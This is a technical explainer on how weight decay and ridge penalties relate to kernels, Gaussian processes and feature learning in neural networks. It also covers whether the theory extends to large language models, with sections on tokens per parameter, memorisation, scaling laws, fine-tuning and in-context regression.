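| | Weight decay on both layers | Ridge penalty, fixed hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Integral of \|f''\| | Integral of (f'')² |
| Shape | Two straight lines | Cubic spline |
| Prediction at t = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Prediction at t = 3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Integral of \|f''\| | 2 | 3 |
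| Integral of (f'')² | Infinite | 6 |

The spline rounds off the peak, which requires it to rise more steeply at the start. Two straight lines have the smallest total slope change, but their sharp corner makes the integral of the squared second derivative infinite.

These exact fits don't rule out a Gaussian process for the first column, because some Gaussian processes also have means that are straight between readings, as in the earlier example by hand. The difference appears when λ is positive. If the middle reading is y instead of 1, the average slope in the data falls by 2y from the first gap to the second. With λ = 0.1 for both penalties, minimising the two objectives gives a fall of 2y − 6λ = 2y − 0.6 for weight decay on both layers, or zero if that is negative, and 2y/(1 + 9λ) = 2y/1.9 for the fixed hidden layer.

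| Middle reading y | Fall in slope, data | Weight decay on both layers | Fixed hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.26 |

With a fixed kernel, doubling every reading doubles the curve (last column). With weight decay on both layers, doubling the readings from 0.3 to 0.6 changes the curve from a flat line to a tent shape. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel cannot reproduce this change, because its mean is always linear in the readings.

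The penalty itself shows the same thing. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function, so a Gaussian prior corresponds to a squared norm, and every such norm satisfies

$$\|f+g\|^2+\|f-g\|^2 = 2\|f\|^2+2\|g\|^2.$$

The integral of $|f''|$ violates the parallelogram law, $\|f+g\|^2 + \|f-g\|^2 = 2\|f\|^2 + 2\|g\|^2$. If f and g each have a single kink of size one, at different places, the left side is 4 + 4 = 8 and the right side is 2 + 2 = 4. The cubic spline's penalty is zero for straight lines, so a matching prior would have to give them infinite variance, and Heiss and colleagues note that even this spline is only a limit of Bayesian solutions.

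### When weight decay does not settle the fit

A Gaussian process has one mean, but several functions can tie for the smallest integral of $|f''|$. With a fourth reading added, the values at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0, 0 and 2. Straight lines between neighbouring points have slopes −2, 0 and 2, a total change of 4. Extending the two outer lines until they meet at t = 1.5 gives a V, whose slope also changes by 4. The two curves predict 0 and −1 at t = 1.5, and mixtures of them give every value in between with the same total change. Savarese and colleagues saw such ties when they trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points with λ = 0.00001. The networks reached visibly different functions with the same minimum cost of 4.35. The initial weights and the path of training must then determine which function a network reaches.

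Extra outputs usually remove the tie. Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024), in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, study networks whose outputs share hidden units, with each output fitting its own labels at the same inputs. In one dimension, the exact fit with the smallest weight penalty is almost always unique and joins the points with straight lines. In the example, adding a second output with the unrelated readings 0, 1, 0 and 1 would mean the V no longer has the smallest penalty. Between the first and last data points, this unique fit is also the minimum-norm fit for a known fixed kernel. With many inputs and many outputs, Nakhleh and colleagues find that each output is approximately a minimum-norm kernel fit, but the trained hidden units determine the kernel. This fits better with the view that a trained network is a ridge fit with a learned kernel than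 with the view that its kernel is fixed from the start.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) derives the analogous penalty for networks with several inputs and a single output. This penalty is also an integral of absolute values, taken over hyperplanes of every orientation in the input space, so the squared norm does not return in higher dimensions.

### The bias that remains as the penalty vanishes

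In the kernel regime, a tiny anchored ridge penalty makes only a tiny difference, because as λ goes to zero its fit tends to the one that unpenalised training reaches. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, prove that this fails once the features change. For wide networks with smooth activation functions and squared error, the minimiser of the anchored ridge objective then tends, as λ goes to zero, to a different exact fit from the one that unpenalised gradient descent with very small steps reaches. The theorem assumes that the matrix of output gradients stays well conditioned along the path of training. Ordinary weight decay does not recover the unpenalised fit in either regime, except in the kernel regime when training starts at zero.

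Their toy model, $f(t) = \theta_1\theta_2 t$ with one reading of 1 at t = 1, shows why. Every pair of parameters with $\theta_1\theta_2 = 1$ fits exactly. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$ constant, so it moves along a hyperbola. From the starting point (2, 0), the outcomes are:

| Method | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no penalty | 2.058 | 0.486 |
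| Anchored ridge, λ → 0 | 2.107 | 0.475 |
| Weight decay, λ → 0 | 1 | 1 |

Anchored ridge finds the exact fit closest to the initial parameters in straight-line distance, whereas training follows a curve and ends at a different exact fit. There, the penalty pulls the parameters partly along the set of exact fits. Moving along this set does not change the training error, so even a tiny penalty eventually moves the parameters. This does not change the predictions in this model, because every exact fit is the same function, but in a real network, parameters that give the same predictions on the training inputs can give different ones elsewhere. The theorem does not bound this change in predictions or determine whether they get worse.

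Whittle and colleagues propose measuring distance along the surface that training can follow. Their geodesic ridge penalises the squared length of the shortest path within that surface, plus a term for movement that leaves the training outputs unchanged. As λ approaches zero, it gives the same fit as unpenalised training. It takes too much computation for large networks, so they replace the shortest path with the path that training took. This penalty, arc ridge, requires storing only one number, the distance travelled so far. Its gradient points back along the path, so it slows training without changing its direction. Arc ridge is therefore a form of early stopping, with training ending where twice λ times the distance travelled equals the size of the loss gradient. For a model with one parameter θ that starts at 0 and fits a reading of 1, training stops at 1/(1 + λ), which is the ordinary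 ridge solution.

The matching prior is called a Riemannian Gibbs process. The probability density of a set of outputs falls off exponentially with the squared length of the shortest path that produces them. If the kernel is fixed, the squared length is a quadratic function of the outputs, and the prior is the Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel. In the toy model the squared length is not quadratic, because the kernel grows as the parameters do. Reaching an output of 100 from (2, 0) has a squared length of about 170 along the hyperbola, compared with 2,500 if the kernel stays at its initial value of 4. Large outputs are therefore far more probable than under the Gaussian process. Whether the priors for different training sets fit together into a single random function is still an open question.

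The experiments compared weight decay, anchored ridge and arc ridge on two pretrained networks, each with a new final layer attached to its outputs. One was a ResNet-18 image network that learned to estimate ages from face photographs, with three runs per setting. The other was the language model DistilBERT, which learned to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews, with two runs. Both were trained on targets with added noise. With strong penalties, weight decay and anchored ridge raised the test error sharply, while arc ridge raised it only mildly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all three had about the same error.

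The second finding makes the theorem less important in practice. The theorem describes the bias that remains in the limit of long training, and early stopping ends training before that limit. The large gaps appeared at penalty strengths that tuning λ on held-out data would avoid. Very strong penalties also made training unstable on the photographs, where the learning rate had to be cut tenfold at the largest strength. The experiments do support the narrower claim that anchored ridge is worse than early stopping at preserving what a pretrained network has learned.

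### When moving away from the start helps

The same pull can improve a network that starts from random weights, because those weights contain little worth preserving. In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018) construct a classification task in d dimensions whose label is $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. One of the first two coordinates is 1 or −1 and the other is zero, while the remaining d − 2 are random signs that carry no information. Four ReLU units can compute $|x_1|-|x_2|$, which gives every label correctly.

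When the label is one of about $d^2/2$ quadratic functions of a $d$-dimensional input, a two-layer network that minimises its training loss plus a very small weight decay penalty provably has an error of at most order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ examples. Any fit with the network's own NTK has an error above some positive constant even with about $d^2$ examples, because the kernel cannot concentrate on that one function. Rotation-invariant kernels have the same limitation.

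The proof uses the margin, which is the smallest value of label (±1) times output over the training examples after all the weights are scaled together to length one. As λ goes to zero with logistic loss, the minimiser's margin approaches the largest that the architecture allows, and a large margin limits the test error. Adding hidden units cannot shrink the largest margin, so this bound does not get worse with more parameters. A vanishing penalty therefore still has a useful role in classification, which is to select a maximum-margin solution. Training need not find the minimum, but for infinitely wide two-layer networks a noisy form of gradient descent provably finds it in a number of steps polynomial in the problem size.

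The theorem compares a regularised network with a kernel, so it does not show that weight decay is necessary. Their simulation addresses this more directly. They trained the same network from the same large initial weights with λ = 0.0005 and with λ = 0, on 200 examples labelled by a smaller network. Both fitted the training data within 50 steps. Over 20,000 steps, the regularised network's weights moved further from their initial values and it generalised better. In the unregularised network, few hidden units changed which examples activated them, as in the kernel regime. Averaged over 20 trials, weight decay therefore helped by taking the network out of the kernel regime. A network that starts with small weights can leave that regime without weight decay.

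### One step of feature learning against the ridge

Feature learning also changes how strongly a given ridge penalty acts. In the deep linear networks of *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, one gradient step multiplies the ridge prediction by a constant that is at least one, so the step partly undoes the shrinkage.

Suppose that the initial kernel matrix is the identity, the label vector $Y$ has length one, and λ = 1. Ridge regression then predicts half of each label. If a training step changes the kernel to $I + 8YY^\top$, the fit predicts 90% of each label, as the original kernel would with λ = 1/9. The kernel change grows with depth, and at the same learning rate it is 385 times as large in the tenth layer as in the first.

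Undoing the shrinkage brings the average prediction closer to the truth but amplifies the noise, so near λ = 0 the step lowers the bias and raises the variance compared with plain ridge regression at the same λ. The step helps overall only for certain data. The paper analyses inputs that vary equally in all directions except one, which has extra variance γ. The signal-to-noise ratio is $\rho^2/\sigma^2$, where ρ is the component of the true coefficients along that direction. With one example for every five input dimensions and γ = 10, the step provably beats the best plain ridge fit if the ratio is between 0.13 and 0.48. With γ = 0.25, the guaranteed range starts at 5.5. These ranges are sufficient conditions, so a gain outside them is possible.

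If γ or ρ is zero, no step size beats ordinary ridge regression with λ = σ², the Bayesian choice. In that case the ridge penalty keeps its Gaussian process meaning, and feature learning can only do harm. This result covers linear networks after a single step, with the penalty added afterwards, so it isolates one mechanism and we cannot use it to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary training.

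### Small penalties and the optimiser

Weight decay can matter even when λ is tiny. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) analyses this case for general losses. Gradient descent first follows the unpenalised path to a set of minimisers of the training loss. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts along that set in the direction that reduces the norm, so a smaller λ delays the drift but doesn't prevent it.

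In the toy model, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the difference $\theta_1^2-\theta_2^2$ shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda\tau}$ over training time τ. With λ = 0.001, the model fits its one data point within about one unit of time and then takes about 350 units to halve the difference. The amount of shrinkage depends on the product of λ and the training time. In the simulation of Wei, Lee and colleagues, which used a learning rate of 0.1, the penalty alone would have shrunk a weight to about 14% of its initial value, even with a coefficient of only 0.0005.

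The objection is therefore right for networks that stop training well before time 1/λ. Their weights still depend on their initial values, and neither the integral of $|f''|$ nor the ridge formula with the after kernel describes these networks, since both assume that training has converged. For image networks like those of Zhang and colleagues, the penalty seems to be a secondary influence, because those networks lost little accuracy on CIFAR-10 without it. The analysis of Boursier and colleagues assumes that the unpenalised path stays bounded, which excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly, and it does not cover test error. They argue that the drift explains grokking because a smaller norm often accompanies better generalisation, but this correlation does not hold for every initialisation.

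Another objection is that weight decay works through the optimiser. This is true of weights that feed into a normalisation layer. Rescaling them leaves the output unchanged, so the penalty can fall towards zero without altering the function, and the penalised loss has no minimum with non-zero weights. But halving the weights doubles their gradient, so each gradient step changes them four times as much relative to their size. For these weights, weight decay therefore controls the effective learning rate and does not correspond to any prior over functions.

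Adaptive optimisers such as Adam need a separate argument. A common variant shrinks every weight by the same small fraction at each step, while dividing each parameter's gradient by a running estimate $s_j$ of its typical size. If training converges and these estimates settle, the shrinkage balances the rescaled gradient. For a ReLU network without biases or normalisation, the algebra behind the after kernel then still gives a ridge formula, but with the kernel

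$$\sum_j \frac{1}{s_j}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

The optimiser thus supplies its own feature weights, which depend on the training gradients. Whittle and colleagues prove their theorem only for plain gradient descent and leave open what happens with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser for hidden layers.

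## Do large language models fall under the theory?

Most of the networks in the previous sections had more parameters than training examples, and many fitted their training data exactly. Large language models learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), so each token of the training text is one example. In published models the tokens outnumber the parameters, usually by a wide margin.

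### Tokens per parameter

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Some other large models of that year had two or three, according to the published figures in Epoch AI's table *training tokens per parameter*.

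Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small share of their parameters, the active ones, for each token. The table below gives both ratios. Its figures come from Epoch AI, *synthetic pretraining tracker* (an individual's compilation of developers' statements), and technical reports by Kimi Team (*Kimi K2*, 2025), DeepSeek (2026) and Motif Technologies (*Motif 3*, 2026).

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Parameters (active) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
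|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 70 billion (all) | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 405 billion (all) | 39 | 39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2025 | 36 trillion | 32 billion (all) | 1,125 | 1,125 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 16 | 484 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 744 billion (40 billion) | 38 | 713 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 21 | 673 |
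| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 32 trillion | 284 billion (13 billion) | 113 | 2,462 |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 314 billion (13.2 billion) | 40 | 947 |

The largest models of 2025 and 2026 have stayed near the Chinchilla ratio if one counts all their parameters, and smaller models are far above it. By comparison, the image network of Zhang and colleagues had 33 parameters per training image.

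These counts somewhat overstate the amount of independent data, because neighbouring tokens are strongly related and other models generated some of the text, including more than 8 of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large. Repetition adds little to the overcount, because most developers seem to train on their text about once, though some report more. OLMo 2 32B, for example, was trained for 1.5 passes. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their parameter counts.

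### How far the fit is from exact

Language models train with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. An exact fit would have a loss of zero. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their experiments predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla, equivalent to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. A model trained in a single pass through its data predicts each token before training on it, so its training loss is practically a test loss.

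Under the same formula, the loss would still be 1.69 nats (2.4 bits) per token with unlimited text and parameters. This limit is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would therefore have to store about 49 bits in each parameter to reproduce its training text exactly. Parameters usually have 16 or 32 bits, so an exact fit is impossible if the estimate is roughly right.

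The measured capacity is much lower still. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that GPT-type models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2.4 bits per token, that is enough for 1.5 tokens per parameter, or 7% of Chinchilla's training text. As the data sets grew, the models memorised more until they reached this capacity, then memorised less and generalised more.

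Large models do memorise some text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, with repeated sequences at greater risk. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that about 1.3% of the outputs it tested from the open model OLMo 3 reproduced a long passage of training text word for word. Such rates are hard to interpret. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that capable models reproduced comparable text from outside the training data just as often, because they were copying from the prompt. A model may also have memorised text that no prompt has yet elicited. Even the highest estimate leaves most of the training text unmemorised, so pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text) does not interpolate.

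### Linear theory when data outnumber parameters

Ridge theory also covers this case. In the earlier example with independent features of equal variance, fitting noise without a penalty adds an excess error of σ²p/(n − p) when p is below n. This is 5% of the noise variance with 20 data points per parameter, and 2.6% with 40. A linear model with these ratios would hardly overfit even without a ridge penalty, so the puzzle of large image networks does not arise in the same form.

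The classical guarantees also become useful. The countable-hypothesis bound depends on how many bits per training token it takes to describe the model. An uncompressed model with 16 bits per parameter takes 0.8 bits per token at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, and 0.014 at that of Qwen3 32B. If the tokens were independent, the test error rate would exceed the training error rate by at most about 53 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. Wilson cites work that adapts such bounds to dependent tokens, and adds that the bounds are consistent with the Chinchilla findings.

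Theory has more difficulty with how the loss changes as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it follows

$$L(p,n) \approx L_\infty + \frac{c_1}{p^{a_1}} + \frac{c_2}{n^{a_2}},$$

with $a_1 \approx 0.34$ and $a_2 \approx 0.28$. Statistical theory normally adds a third term for the variance of the fitted coefficients, which grows with p. Nobody needed that term to fit the measurements.

### One pass through the data as a ridge penalty

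Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, explain the missing term with a model that they can solve. The inputs are Gaussian with infinitely many components, and the variance of component j is $j^{-\alpha}$, with α above 1. The signal on component j is $j^{-\beta}$, as in the power-law examples above. The fitted model sees only p random mixtures of the components. Stochastic gradient descent uses each of the n examples once, with an initial step size η that shrinks during training. For β between 1 and α + 1, the test error above the noise level is, up to constants and logarithms,

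$$\frac{1}{p^{\beta-1}} + \frac{1}{(n\eta)^{(\beta-1)/\alpha}} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\min\{p,\,(n\eta)^{1/\alpha}\}}{n}.$$

A model with p parameters can represent roughly the first p components, and the signal on the rest, about $p^{1-\beta}$, gives the first term. Gradient descent with n steps of size η learns the components whose variance exceeds about 1/(nη), as early stopping does. These are the first $k = (n\eta)^{1/\alpha}$, and the signal beyond them gives the second term. The last term is the noise from estimating k coefficients, or p if p is smaller, from n readings.

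Ridge regression with penalty λ has its cut-off near λ/n when the effective dimension is small compared with n, so one pass through the data acts like a ridge penalty of about 1/η. With α = β = 2, a step size of order one and a million examples, k is about 1,000. The fit therefore estimates about that many coefficients, however many parameters the model has, and the noise copied into the fit is about 0.1% of σ². An exact fit would have an effective dimension of a million.

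This explains why the variance need not grow with p. If α = β and η is constant, the variance shrinks at the same rate as the second term, so a fitted formula absorbs it into the constant $c_2$. If β is below α, the variance shrinks faster than the second term. In simulations with α = β = 2, Lin and colleagues fitted exponents of 1.07 for parameters and 0.49 for data, close to the predicted 1 and 0.5.

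They conjecture that language models follow clean power laws for the same reason, since models that see their data once or a few times are often "underfitted". In support, they cite experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the simple formula failed after up to seven passes over the data.

### What a matching power law shows

The theory and the measurements agree on the form of the law, but less well on the exponents. In the linear model, even with the best step size, the data exponent is $(\beta - 1)/\max(\alpha, \beta)$, so it is at most $a_1/(1+a_1)$, where $a_1 = \beta - 1$ is the parameter exponent. For $a_1 = 0.34$ the limit is 0.25, slightly below the measured 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues later re-estimated the parameter exponent as 0.35 and the data exponent as 0.37, which is further above the corresponding limit of 0.26.

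On these figures, language models gain more from additional data than the linear model allows. Feature learning could explain this, since it speeds up learning in the theory of Bordelon and colleagues for image networks. But the mismatch is only suggestive, because the two estimates of the data exponent differ by 0.09 and the linear theory concerns squared error, not cross-entropy.

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence that a language model is a linear fit with fixed features, because the theory has two free parameters, α and β, to match two measured exponents, and other mechanisms also produce power laws. A real test would measure α and β from a model's kernel and the text, then use them to predict the exponents. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still list predicting scaling laws among the field's open problems.

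*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) shows that in the linear model, if α exceeds β, repeated examples are as good as fresh ones, up to constants, for about $n^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ passes. With α = 2 and β = 1.5, these passes raise the data exponent from 0.25 to 0.33, so halving the error takes 8 times as much data instead of 16. If β is at least α, extra passes do not improve the rate. The prediction that repetition can help fits the finding of Muennighoff and colleagues that up to about four passes over a text are nearly as good as new text.

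### Language models with more parameters than tokens

The supply of text is growing much more slowly than computing power, so developers may eventually have to train models with many parameters relative to their training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) created this situation deliberately by training models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters for several passes over only 200 million tokens of web text. The largest model had seven parameters per token, 140 times Chinchilla's ratio.

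With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the model with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher test loss than the one with 600 million, even after Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for both models was 3.2, and the loss fell steadily with size. The gap between the loss and its estimated limit of 3.43 shrank in proportion to $p^{-1.02}$.

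This agrees with the random-features result that adding parameters never worsens generalisation when λ is tuned. The agreement is only qualitative, because weight decay in a network trained with an adaptive optimiser is not a ridge penalty on a fixed basis. Still, this is the best evidence that the lessons of ridge regression carry over to overparameterised language models.

Another result from Kim and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a fixed kernel. Averaging the outputs of three separately trained models of 300 million parameters gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single infinitely large model. With random features, the average of many finite models is close to kernel ridge regression with a larger penalty, so it should not beat a well-tuned infinite model. Kim and colleagues suggest that separate training runs learn different useful features. They extrapolated the limit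 from only four model sizes, but the gap was larger than their reported uncertainty. With unlimited averaging the loss would fall to about 3.34, while the estimated limit for a single model varied by at most 0.02 between runs.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the additive formula in the same regime, with up to 400 million tokens. The formula implies that halving the data raises the loss by the same amount at every model size, but the increase was greater for larger models. The paper replaced it with a formula in which the scarcer resource limits the loss.

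This finding does not contradict the linear regression theorem, which holds only up to constant factors. The sum of two positive terms is between the larger term and twice that term, so the theorem is consistent with either a sum or a maximum. But the two can give different losses. Suppose halving the data raises the data term from 0.05 to 0.1. With a sum, the loss rises by 0.05 for every model. With a maximum, the loss stays the same for a small model with a parameter term of 0.1 and rises by 0.05 for a large model with a parameter term of 0.01.

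### Fine-tuning with a fixed tangent kernel

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model fits the setting the theory describes. A user may adjust 100 million parameters or more with a couple of dozen examples, and the model often predicts well on new ones. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether fine-tuning is regression with a fixed neural tangent kernel computed at the pretrained weights.

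One of their main conditions is, roughly, that the pretrained model already does well on the task. The earlier one-parameter example of lazy training shows why this matters. The slope of w² changed by 41% when training raised w² from 1 to 2. Starting from w = 1.4, where w² is already 1.96, the slope changes by only 1%, so the kernel, which is the square of the slope, stays almost fixed.

The wording of the task can bring a language model closer to this situation. To classify a film review, one can attach a new, randomly initialised output layer to the model, or add "It was" and a blank to the review and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" filling the blank. The second method uses what the model has already learned about words. In experiments on 14 language tasks, Malladi and colleagues found that this kind of prompting often leads to kernel-like training.

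They also extended the theory to Adam. Early in training, Adam moves each parameter by about the same amount whatever the size of its gradient, so the kernel becomes

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j}\Big).$$

This kernel changes if one swaps x and x', so it cannot be the covariance of a Gaussian process. Fine-tuning with Adam can therefore follow a fixed kernel without producing a Gaussian process mean.

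The kernel view also helps to explain LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a low-rank addition BA. A starts with random entries and B starts at zero. For two examples with layer inputs h and h' and gradients g and g' with respect to the layer's output, full fine-tuning contributes $(g\cdot g')(h\cdot h')$ to the kernel. LoRA initially contributes $(g\cdot g')(Ah\cdot Ah')$. If A has r rows and its entries have variance 1/r, then $Ah\cdot Ah'$ equals $h\cdot h'$ on average. When h and h' are at right angles, the typical deviation is $1/\sqrt r$ times the product of their lengths, or 12.5% of that product for r = 64. LoRA thus starts with nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning while training far fewer parameters.

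*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) extends these tests to a larger model, reporting a check of lazy training on LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. It also reviews a method that adds a squared penalty on the parameters to keep the linear approximation accurate. The method then uses the kernel's eigenvalues to predict performance and choose which layers to train.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), Ren and Sutherland use the tangent kernel to calculate how one gradient step on a question and its answer changes the probability of other answers to other questions. This helps to explain some hallucinations after fine-tuning, such as when a model answers one question with phrases or facts it learned for another. The calculation holds for any single small step, so its success does not show that the kernel stays fixed over thousands of steps.

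How long it stays fixed probably depends on the task. In wide networks, the gap between a network and its linear approximation grows with the number of examples, and a couple of dozen is very few. The training that turns a base model into a finished product is much longer, so evidence from small classification tasks does not extend to it. DeepSeek's, for example, consists of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a final stage in which one model learns from several specialised ones.

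### A pretrained kernel already contains learned features

The tangent kernel of a pretrained model depends on the weights that pretraining produced. Two reviews that share no words can have similar gradients if the model has learned that both express disappointment. In a randomly initialised network, this shared sentiment would not make their gradients similar.

Like the kernels of Wei and colleagues' pretrained image networks, this kernel does not depend on the new task's labels, so ridge theory can treat it as fixed.

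The theory can then explain why fine-tuning millions of parameters on a few examples need not overfit, but not why pretraining produces a suitable kernel. Successful kernel accounts of fine-tuning are therefore more consistent with the view that a trained network is a ridge fit with a learned kernel. They do not support the view that networks generalise with the kernel they had at random initialisation.

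### Ridge regression inside the prompt

A language model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In 2022, Garg and colleagues studied this in-context learning by training transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on artificial regression problems. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs from a new random linear function, followed by an input whose output the transformer had to predict.

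Their inputs had 20 coordinates. Without noise, the minimum-norm fit to ten examples has on average half the error of predicting zero, and twenty examples determine the function completely. The transformer's error closely followed that of the minimum-norm fit as the number of examples grew. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise to the outputs in similar experiments, the predictions came close to those of ridge regression with λ equal to the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients.

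This value of λ follows from the training task. When the coefficients and noise are Gaussian, the ridge prediction with this λ is the posterior mean, which has the smallest expected squared error. Any network that learns this task well must therefore reproduce ridge regression's predictions, whatever its internal workings. This result applies to the function the network computes from its prompt, and the network's own weights need not be a ridge fit to its training data.

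Training on many different tasks also matters. In 2023 Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on a small set of linear functions tended to memorise that set, and approached ridge regression on new functions only when the set was large enough. A model trained on text has seen few prompts of this kind. Its examples consist of words, and the rules that connect them are not drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Researchers have to test such a model on a particular task to establish whether it behaves like ridge regression there.
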